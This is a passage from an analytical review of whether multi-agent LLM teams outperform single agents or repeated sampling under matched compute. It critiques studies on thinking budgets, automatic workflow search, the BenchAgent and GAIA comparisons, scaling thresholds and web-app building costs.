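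Fortunately, Tran and Kiela also counted the questions that only one system got right, for the single agent and the sequential team at 1,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone was right on 124 questions and the team alone on 72. That is a lead of 4.4 points, with a paired margin of 2.3. With Qwen the counts were 96 and 60, for a lead of 3.1 points and a margin of 2.1. So the advantage over the sequential team looks real for these two models. (According to the appendix, the model being tested also graded the answers, which adds some noise to all the scores.)

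It may be smaller for stronger models. With no thinking limit, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the sequential team.

### Budgets that Gemini did not follow

Debate's 8-point lead at 100 tokens comes partly from a fault in the budget control. The lowest thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 128 tokens, according to Google's documentation, but splitting 100 tokens across a debate's four thinking calls would give each call only 25. The debates on FRAMES used 317 thinking tokens with a limit of 100 and 315 with a limit of 500. Both totals are about 80 per call, which suggests that every call ran with the minimum budget. The single agent used 84 tokens in total at the 100-token limit.

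Debate's lead at 100 tokens falls from 8.0 points to 4.2 without Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 2.2 with only the two open models, which kept to the limit. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how a program can enforce a token limit on open models by inserting the marker that ends the thinking. Commercial interfaces may offer only what Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls a "soft limit".

With a 10,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported usage was 1,687 tokens, but its visible reasoning was only about 250 words, or roughly 359 tokens. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 barely changed the length of the visible text. Tran and Kiela conclude that the interface inflates its token counts.

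That conclusion is probably wrong. According to Google, the visible text is a summary, while the budget, the reported count and the bill cover the full hidden reasoning, so a gap between 1,687 and 359 tokens is to be expected. The same problem affects the finding that sequential teams produce more visible reasoning than a single agent, since several calls produce several summaries. But even by the reported count, the single agent left more than 80% of its budget unused.

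Tran and Kiela wrote a longer prompt to get the model to think more. It tells the model to identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations, choose one and then answer. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the prompt raised Flash's reported thinking on MuSiQue from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens and its accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%.

The prompt also changes what the model thinks about, so it does more than correct for unused budget. It lowered Qwen's score on MuSiQue from 27.1% to 24.8% at the same limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on FRAMES from 60.0% to 45.0% at 500 tokens. Searching for alternative readings may help little when a question has one intended meaning.

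For Gemini 3 models, Google recommends setting a thinking level, such as low, medium or high, instead of a token budget. Researchers who want to match thinking tokens on these models will have to use the counts reported after each run.

### Reworded questions

A model may have seen benchmark questions during training, so Tran and Kiela also tested two reworded versions of MuSiQue. The light version replaces stock phrases, for example "founded" with "established". For the deep version, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each question completely, aiming to preserve its meaning and answer.

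| Model, 1,000 tokens | System | Original | Light | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single agent | 33.1% | 32.6% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sequential team | 28.7% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Single agent | 26.0% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Sequential team | 22.9% | 22.4% | 22.5% |

Tran and Kiela interpret the pattern as a sign that models had memorized the original questions. But Flash did better on the rewritten questions, and a model that relied on memorized wording should do worse on them. MuSiQue's questions are simpler questions joined together, which can make them awkward to read, so the rewriting may just have made them clearer.

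The wording had little effect on the comparison with teams. The single agent outscored the teams by 2.5 to 6.0 points in all twelve comparisons, which covered both models, three wordings and two token limits.

### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a single agent should win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The data processing inequality then gives

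I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Processing C into messages M can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. The best possible error rate from C is at least as low as the best possible rate from M, because someone who has C can write M from it and then apply whatever rule the team would have used.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give an example of how much information a message can lose. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. Sharing those estimates doesn't help them tell whether the connectors match, so they need to share the connector types. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the facts to one model gave all 60.

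The inequality is correct, but it is about an ideal reader with unlimited computation. Such a reader would gain nothing even from chain of thought, because reasoning R that a model derives from a question Q contains no information about the answer Y that isn't already in Q. Formally, I(Y; Q, R) = I(Y; Q). Yet the single agent's average rose from 29.0% to 42.7% as its thinking limit increased from 100 to 5,000 tokens.

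A reader with limited computation benefits when someone else has done some of the work. For example, the number 8,633 determines its own prime factors, so a message that lists 89 and 97 adds no Shannon information, but it saves the reader the factoring. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a computationally limited observer can extract. Computation can create this kind of information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it.

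Chu and Shen measured the same limit in a language model. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked for one entry. Given the same message each time, the model was right in 22 of 25 cases with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and in all 25 with up to 32,768.

The argument also assumes that the single agent's context contains everything behind the team's messages, but the team's separate calls may produce ideas that the single agent never produces. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 72 questions that only the sequential team got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's visible reasoning 41.7% of the time and in the single agent's 12.5% of the time. The pattern reversed on the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, with 18.6% for the team and 42.7% for the single agent.

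### Corrupted reasoning and long histories

Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models use their contexts imperfectly and predict that teams of agents will become competitive when a single agent's context gets worse. To test this, they let Qwen think for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the text of its reasoning, and had it answer from the damaged version.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
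|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced at random | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team's only sizeable lead came with 70% of tokens replaced at random. Its leads of 1.1 points with 70% of tokens masked and 0.3 points with half deleted could easily be luck. Under the heaviest replacement, both systems scored about what they had scored with a limit of 100 thinking tokens (20.0% and 22.0%). The damage may have removed the benefit of thinking, in which case the team would still have an advantage from the outputs its workers write for each other, which do not count as thinking tokens.

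A thousand tokens is short for a modern model, so this experiment does not test long contexts. Anchan and Sen study the more realistic case, in which an agent's history grows and makes each new step less reliable. They compare one agent that keeps its whole history with a chain of agents that each do one step and leave a note for the next.

Suppose each step adds k tokens to the history and each note has s tokens. Measure the loss from a step as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so that losses add up over a task. Let this loss rise by λ for every token of context, and let h be the extra loss from relying on a note. Over a task of L steps, the single agent reads on average kL/2 − s more tokens than a fresh agent at each step after the first. The chain of agents does better when this costs more than the notes, or λ(kL/2 − s) > h, which gives

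L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

With k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so the chain wins from 22 steps onwards. If context length does no harm (λ = 0), no task is long enough for the chain to win. Tran and Kiela assume this in their proof, and it may be nearly true of the short questions they tested.

Anchan and Sen then had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, track the running balance of ledgers in which some transactions refer back to earlier ones. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next. The single agent kept everything in one conversation. Both systems could use up to 512 tokens per transaction.

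| Transactions | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, team | Tokens generated, single agent | Tokens generated, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The team generated more tokens on the two shorter tasks, so the fairest comparison is at 100 transactions. There the two systems generated almost the same number, but the single agent read ten times as many as the team because it reread its history at every step. Its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000.

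This result supports using fresh contexts, but not necessarily multiple agents. A single agent could write itself a note after every five transactions and clear its history, and it would be equivalent to the team in Anchan and Sen's model. The single agent in the ledger test could not do this, so the test leaves out the strongest single-agent baseline for long tasks.

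## Do role-based and automatically designed agent teams beat repeated sampling?

When repeated samples vote on an answer, each sample attempts the whole problem. A team can instead give each agent a smaller problem and only the material it needs. Role-based teams divide a task by type of work, while in automatically designed teams, software decides how to divide it.

### Fixed roles and searched workflows

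MetaGPT simulates a software company using roles that people fixed in advance. Each agent works from earlier documents, so a requirement the product manager agent leaves out will probably be missing from the finished program.

AFlow searches for a workflow instead, and represents each candidate as Python code. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes this kind of search for its own variant, OneFlow:

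1. The program starts with the simplest workflow, a single model call. It tests this on sample questions with known answers and stores the score and the failures.
2. It picks one of the workflows tested so far, favouring those that scored well.
3. A designer model reads that workflow and its failures and writes a changed version. In OneFlow, another model then revises the proposal to make it cheaper.
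4. The program tests the new workflow, compares it with the one it came from, and records the change so that the designer doesn't repeat it.

OneFlow repeats this for 20 rounds and keeps the best workflow. When Jwalapuram and colleagues ran AFlow, they also allowed 20 rounds and tested each candidate five times. With 32 validation questions, the search could take up to 3,200 trial runs before the system answered any test questions.

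### Six frameworks against a vote over five samples

Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six automatic frameworks with self-consistency over five samples. Besides AFlow, MAS-Zero and ADAS (the "meta agent" system described earlier), they tested DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra. DyLAN lets four agents interact for up to three rounds and keeps the most useful ones. MaAS uses a controller to pick a sequence of steps for each question, and MAS-Orchestra uses a model trained to delegate to other agents.

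The tests were GPQA Diamond, HLE-Maths (very hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam), SWE-Bench Lite (real bugs in Python projects) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of documents). The table gives accuracy and total cost, including the search for a workflow, with GPT-5, one of four models in the study.

| System | GPQA Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
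|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 87.1%, $7 | 29.9%, $34 | 43.9%, $15 | 83.3%, $13 |
| Vote over five | 87.4%, $46 | 33.9%, $116 | 57.1%, $286 | 83.9%, $67 |
| DyLAN | 82.3%, $38 | 35.5%, $115 | 56.0%, $227 | 76.2%, $46 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8%, $637 | 38.2%, $1,288 | 45.5%, $998 | 71.6%, $1,370 |
| ADAS | 85.2%, $832 | 34.6%, $847 | 27.2%, $125 | 67.6%, $650 |
| AFlow | 84.1%, $275 | 32.7%, $785 | 39.1%, $998 | 75.8%, $190 |
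| MaAS | 87.0%, $39 | 35.3%, $221 | 32.7%, $95 | 81.6%, $126 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5%, $42 | 37.6%, $147 | 41.8%, $84 | 77.9%, $87 |

With GPT-5, no framework beat the vote except on HLE-Maths. On BrowseComp-Plus, none beat it with any of the four models. The paper's summary lists the extra cost as up to ten times, but its table shows MAS-Zero costing more than 20 times as much as the vote on BrowseComp-Plus. DyLAN is the closest to a compute-matched comparison, at 69% to 99% of the vote's cost, and it beat the vote on one of four tests.

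HLE-Maths is the exception. MAS-Zero beat the vote by 4.3 points there, but at 11 times the cost, and a vote with the same budget could have used about 55 samples. MAS-Orchestra's 3.7-point lead is more impressive because the system cost only 27% more than the vote. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% and the vote 26.2% at almost the same cost. That result comes from a single run on 168 questions, and MaAS could use a "Programmer" component on this test that the vote lacked, so code may have produced part of the gain. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that complex designs are worthwhile only when the underlying model is already strong.

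The vote also had an advantage because, for both single-model baselines, the paper reports the best score from the different frameworks' test runs. Luck alone would put the best of six equally good runs about 1.3 standard deviations above their average. The costs also suggest that the baselines came from different set-ups. On SWE-Bench Lite, the five-sample vote cost 19 times as much as one chain of thought, so its 13-point lead over that single answer does not reliably measure what voting adds. The paper's claim that automatic designs consistently do worse is also slightly too strong. On GPQA Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote by 4.2 points, or only seven questions, with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and it cost less each time.

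### What the generated systems do

Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined the systems' designs and found that seven of 14 final AFlow workflows ran one prompt three times and aggregated the answers, which is effectively self-consistency. Four of these seven scored below the self-consistency baseline, as might be expected, since the baseline used five samples rather than three. Answering with such a workflow takes little compute, so most of AFlow's compute must go to the search, and a user could have written this workflow without searching.

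DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5, so they had little to discuss. Their roles didn't matter much. A team of four generic assistants scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for a team with specialists such as a physicist and a chemist.

MAS-Zero first produces four simple answers, then five more from workflows it designs, and a verifier chooses among the nine. The verifier chose an answer from the designed workflows less than 15% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards answers that come first in the prompt. That is plausible, but the verifier may also have judged the simple answers to be better. Because the simple answers always come first, the answers would have to be shuffled to separate the two explanations.

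The systems that choose a workflow for each question hardly adapted the workflow to the question. On BrowseComp-Plus, MaAS averaged 1.4 calls per question, and most were plain calls. MAS-Orchestra chose debate 85% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 79% of the time on the much harder HLE-Maths.

The inspection also casts doubt on ADAS's original results. Its developers told Jwalapuram and colleagues that they had scored every generated design on the test set and reported the best. Even if 30 designs were equally good, the top score would be about two standard deviations above the average by chance. When Jwalapuram and colleagues chose designs on separate validation questions, accuracy often peaked early in the search and then fell.

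### Running the whole team in one conversation

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* is more favourable to automatic design, but not to separate agents. It has one model play every role of a finished workflow in a single conversation. Each role's instructions are added to the end of the conversation, so the model sees everything written so far and can reuse the cached prefix. The table shows average results for GPT-4o mini on six tests of coding, maths and question answering. The costs exclude the search for the workflow.

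| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, five samples | 73.1% | $4.92 |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9% | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7% | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0% | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 79.4% | $1.71 |

OneFlow run in a single conversation beat self-consistency by 6.3 points on average, at about a third of the cost. However, something went wrong with the self-consistency baseline on MATH, which scored 37.7% while a single chain of thought scored 50.9%. All the methods ran at temperature 0, so the five samples should have been nearly identical, and voting could hardly have lowered the score by 13 points. Without MATH, self-consistency and a single chain of thought both average 80.2%, and OneFlow in a single conversation averages 84.4%.

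That leaves a gain of about four points, which could come from the prompts. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and revised them over 20 rounds using a fifth of each dataset, while nobody tuned the chain-of-thought prompt in the same way. The cost savings from caching are theoretical for GPT-4o mini. In a test on the open model Qwen3-8B, AFlow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 seconds with separate calls.

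*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) searched 28,568 puzzle-solving workflows for useful coordination patterns. Workflows with debate scored 0.18 on average, and those without it scored 0.17. Workflows with shared memory averaged 0.23, compared with 0.15 for those without it, but cost twice as much. These are correlations, and workflows with shared memory may have differed in other ways too.

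### A task built for a team

Defenders of agent teams can object that most of these tests don't require a team. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that a question a single agent can solve without coordination can't test whether a workflow's structure helps.

Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore built a synthetic financial task with obvious parts. In one problem, three investors have each sold Nvidia shares but still have to account for buying them. The model must find which investor has the earliest date on which buying those shares would have given a 1% profit overall. For each investor, it has to collect the other trades, work out the profit so far, calculate the highest price the investor could have paid for the Nvidia shares, and look for days with a low enough price. The steps for one investor depend on each other but not on the steps for the other investors,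 so a team can handle the three investors in parallel.

The researchers also designed a team by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, an extractor agent finds the trades and prices, and a calculator agent works out the required price from those extracts alone. With GPT-5, the team reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the five-sample vote, and cost 16% more. The project page by Jwalapuram and colleagues gives 96.7% and 49.1%, respectively. The best automatic framework, MAS-Orchestra, reached 63.0%, while MAS-Zero scored 33.8% and cost more than $9,000.

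Ordinary Python code decided which agent ran when, kept each investor's data separate and compared the final dates, so no model had to plan the work, keep track of its progress or pick the winner. The expert had also worked out the right sequence of steps, which the prompts used in the vote left to the model.

The result is strong evidence that a good decomposition run by reliable code helps, and weaker evidence that having several agents does. A useful control would give a single GPT-5 agent the same list of steps and a Python interpreter. A program produced the answer key, so an agent that wrote a similar program could in principle solve every problem. The team's design also did little for a weaker model. GPT-4o scored 22.6% with it and 22.1% with the vote, because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors.

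*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared fixed workflows, tuned by hand on validation data, with a ReAct agent that used the same tools but chose its own next step. The fixed workflows usually scored higher and, on average, cost less than half as much.

#### Better automatic division

Software may be getting better at dividing tasks. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes InFlowOp, a system that splits a task into its smallest parts and estimates how well each available agent fits each part. It then merges parts when that lowers an overall estimate of risk and running time. While the workflow runs, the system checks each result against conditions written beforehand. If an agent had what it needed but failed, the system gives the part to another agent. If the agent lacked something it needed, the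 system divides that part again.

Guo and colleagues tested InFlowOp, which divides a task among agents, on their benchmark BRAID, which combines several questions into one task. With the same limit on turns, InFlowOp beat a single agent with all the tools by 7 to 12 points across six models. How it divided the task mattered most. With Qwen3.5-9B, the single agent scored 17.4%, a workflow built by a simpler greedy search scored 15.5%, and InFlowOp's initial division scored 22.2%. Adding checks during the run and a record of each agent's past successes raised InFlowOp's score to 25.1%.

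This is one of the better results for automatic design, but the baseline was a single attempt rather than a vote. The baseline was also weak in places. On maths, GPT-5.6-luna scored 58.2% as a single agent with tools but 66.7% in one plain call without them, so InFlowOp's 74.3% is a smaller improvement than it looks. Each task also contains several questions. Where these don't depend on each other, the natural control would be a single agent that answers them one at a time, with a fresh context for each.

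### Six teams with the same tools

Published systems are hard to compare because they usually come with their own tools, answer formats and scoring. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six of them in a shared framework, BenchAgent, which gives each one the same model (GPT-4.1), available tools, scoring and logging. The single agent runs for up to 15 steps and can send web research to a search helper. The main study covers 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, with three runs each. A separate test on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web research, files and tools, used one run.

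| System | Ten benchmarks | Tokens on them, relative to single agent | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, and it did so in all three runs. However, one benchmark, BBH, accounted for about 65 of the 101 questions in its net gain. Without BBH, its lead falls from 3.1 points to 1.2.

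Of the other five, Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so their lower scores don't show how they would do with the same budget. Debate and ChatEval used more tokens and still scored lower. Some teams did well on particular tests. ChatEval scored 85.3% on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, against 63.1% for the single agent. But it used nearly 14 times as many tokens there, and the study had no repeated-sampling baseline to show how a single agent would score with the same budget. On the AIME maths competition, ChatEval scored 4.4%, against 48.9% for the single agent.

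#### The Claude Code result

On GAIA, Fu and colleagues also tested a team that created agents while it ran. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but with GPT-4.1 as the model. The team scored 66.7% with about 53,000 tokens per task, while Jarvis scored 46.7% with 332,000. A 20-point lead on 165 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

The cause is much less clear. Claude Code had its own tools, instructions and way of batching tasks, and some of its limits are unknown. The study has no single-agent run of Claude Code, which would show how much the team contributed. Oddly, the Claude Code team scored 60.4% on the easiest level and 69.2% on the hardest, while Jarvis fell from 66.0% to 19.2%. The surviving logs are incomplete and contain only three web searches, so they don't explain how the team solved research tasks.

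A better model can produce a gain of similar size without a team. When Fu and colleagues ran BenchAgent's single agent with GLM-5, the agent solved 108 of 165 tasks (65.5%), compared with 110 for the Claude Code team. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9%, and all six rebuilt teams scored lower.

### How coordination loses answers

A team can fail even when one of its members has the right answer. Cemri and colleagues' 2025 catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems includes poorly specified roles and tasks, breakdowns in communication between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Repeated sampling with voting can also fail because the model misreads the question, but it avoids communication failures because the samples don't exchange messages.

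Fu and colleagues compared the first ChatEval agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 GSM8K problems. The team turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only six, a net loss of 8 percentage points in accuracy. In one case, agents had stated the correct answer, but it was lost before the final output. Fu and colleagues suggest checking whether correct answers are kept at each step, which would help to separate errors in reasoning from failures to pass on a correct answer.

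### Teams that generate ideas

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared ideas for six problem-solving tasks with no single right answer and found that LLM teams were more creative than single agents. Its headline effect of 1.5 standard deviations is the LLM teams' lead over human teams, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adding agents.

Agent teams can produce good ideas that lack diversity. A single agent can produce more diverse ideas than a team given the same prompts, and each agent added to a team increases diversity by less. Roles can reduce diversity further, since groups dominated by an authority figure produce less diverse ideas than groups of junior agents. A fair comparison for brainstorming would therefore give one model the same compute as the team to generate ideas independently, then measure the quality and diversity of both sets.

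## Do agent teams pay off on long tasks with tools?

Most of the tests so far require only a short answer. An agent that builds a website or researches a company takes many steps, searching, running code and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Several agents can do some independent parts of the job at once, and the time this saves matters more when the job can take an hour. A single agent's context also fills up with search results and error messages. A majority vote is usually impossible because no two attempts produce the same website.

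A team of agents might produce better results than a single agent, produce them sooner, or finish a task that is too large for one context. Each claim needs its own baseline. Better results should be compared with those of a single agent given the same compute, and speed with the time a single agent takes to reach the same quality. For oversized tasks, the comparison should be with a single agent that saves notes and continues from them in an empty context.

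### Gains and losses on six kinds of task

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their outputs. In the centralized team, a lead agent delegates work and combines the results. In the decentralized team, agents debate as equals. The hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also send each other some messages.

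*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, design and benchmark. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows average success rates from the revised preprint. Three of the independent team's scores are approximate because the preprint gives them only as relative changes.

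| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
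| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% |

Teams did far better than the single agent on company analysis and far worse on Minecraft. On most of the other tasks, the difference was smaller. Averaged over all the tasks, the centralized team scored 46.3% and the single agent 46.6%.

Judging from the logs, the two extremes seem to differ because a question about a merger divides more naturally among agents than a Minecraft task does. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. For the merger question, one agent can read the news, another can read the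 company's filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other.

#### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues report holding compute constant at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But the single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 between them. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralized team 27.7. Their success rates were almost the same, but the centralized team had about a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens.

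This makes the teams' losses more convincing, because they lost despite the extra compute. It also makes their 28-point gain on company analysis less impressive. That gain is too large to be luck, since even with 50 questions the margin of error would be about 19 points. However, the independent team, whose agents didn't communicate, gained about 20 of the 28 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from doing more research, and a single agent with 30 or 40 steps might have got some of it too.

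#### A threshold at 45%

According to Kim and colleagues, teams are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive this threshold from a regression that predicts the success rate of each configuration. In the regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

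This threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were known exactly, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. The preprint calls the threshold its most robust finding, but the p-value it cites, 0.004, is for a different coefficient, which shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where the single agent does well. The coefficient that produces the threshold has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

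Better evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which Kim and colleagues added after they proposed the threshold. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the model-benchmark combinations. The individual scores reproduce that figure if "teams" means the best of the four designs. In all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, at least one team beat it. But the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck, especially with only 20 tasks per test. The average of the four teams beat the single agent in only six of these nine cases.

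The other half of the rule holds up better. In all nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, the average team did worse. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because a single agent that scores highly by luck will tend to look better than an equally good team. The other benchmarks also include exceptions, such as Workbench, where the decentralized team led by 3.5 points even though the single agent was well above the threshold.

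#### From 180 configurations to 260

The study's claims became more modest when it added two software benchmarks to the original four, growing from 180 configurations to 260. Its regression originally had a cross-validated R² of 0.513, so it predicted about half of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. R² is now 0.373, or 0.413 if the regression measures a model's capability by its single-agent scores on the same benchmarks. A much simpler regression using only a model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate add very little predictive power.

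Both versions report that the regression correctly predicts the best design 87% of the time. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary of the first version, described this as success on unseen tasks. The journal article claims this accuracy only for new configurations within the same kinds of task, and calls the threshold a practical rule rather than a universal principle. Even this narrower claim may be optimistic for new models. On BrowseComp-Plus, the regression predicted that the hybrid team would do best with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but a centralized or decentralized team did best with each.

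Kim and Liu wrote that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. According to the revised preprint, this figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' logs. It does not mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since they failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% versus 53.4%).

### Fifty web applications

The Claude Code team that Fu and colleagues tested had no single-agent control. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) includes such a control for two recent models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, both alone and as the lead of a team with up to five subagents running at once. Browser agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons.

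| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Difference (95% interval) | Cost per app, single agent → team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 |
| Sol, max | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 |
| Opus, max | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 → $122 |

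Only Sol's team at medium effort had a statistically significant lead, and it cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent. Most of the extra cost came from cached input, because each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working history, and the program resends both with every call. For Opus at max effort, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

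#### An equal-cost estimate

Vals AI did not run a single agent at the same cost as Sol's $3.07 team, but the two single-agent results on either side allow a rough estimate. The team's cost is 51% of the way from $1.22 to $4.82. If the score rises in a straight line with cost, a single agent would reach

77.6 + 0.51 × (89.0 − 77.6) = 83.5%.

Each extra dollar usually helps less than the last, so a logarithmic scale may be more realistic. On that scale, $3.07 is 67% of the way, which gives an estimate of 85.3%. The team scored 84.9%, between the two estimates, so its lead over the cheaper single agent may come entirely from the extra spending.

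These are estimates from two points, each with its own error, and Vals AI ran each set-up only once. But a user could achieve the lower estimate without knowing the true curve. Running a random 51% of the applications at max effort and the rest at medium would cost $3.07 on average, with an expected score of 83.5%. Using both models would do slightly better for the same average cost. Giving about 65% of the applications to Opus and the rest to Sol, both at medium effort, would have an expected score of 86.6%.

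The teams' prompts may also have given them an advantage. Vals AI told each lead to split up the work, delegate it, then integrate and verify the result. The single agent's prompt was otherwise the same, so it apparently had no explicit instruction to check its work.

### How much of the gain needs a team?

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents that build whole programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. They helped more on hard tasks. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent achieved most of that larger gain, at far lower cost than a team, when Zhang added one sentence to its prompt telling it to try out a working reference program first.

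The gain from subagents was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work more often when it works alone. That fits the Vals AI results, where teams added little to the set-ups that already scored about 90%. It also suggests that a measured advantage for teams can go out of date quickly, since better single agents may do the same checking themselves.

Zhang also tested the value of a fresh context without using a team. In long runs, one single-agent setup periodically started a new session with an empty conversation, while another resumed its old conversation. The agent with fresh sessions made faster early progress in every comparison. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, where long histories made a single agent unreliable, lacked a similar control. A single agent can therefore get at least some of the benefit of giving each subagent its own context.

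The teams also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which was closer to how the original developers had organised their programs. This difference may be harder to reproduce with a single agent. Dividing work among agents requires deciding where one part ends and the next begins. A single agent could follow the same plan, but Zhang considers subagents worth using for tasks that benefit from modular code, as well as for tasks where a single agent stops checking too early or keeps editing for a long time with little improvement.

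### Faster results

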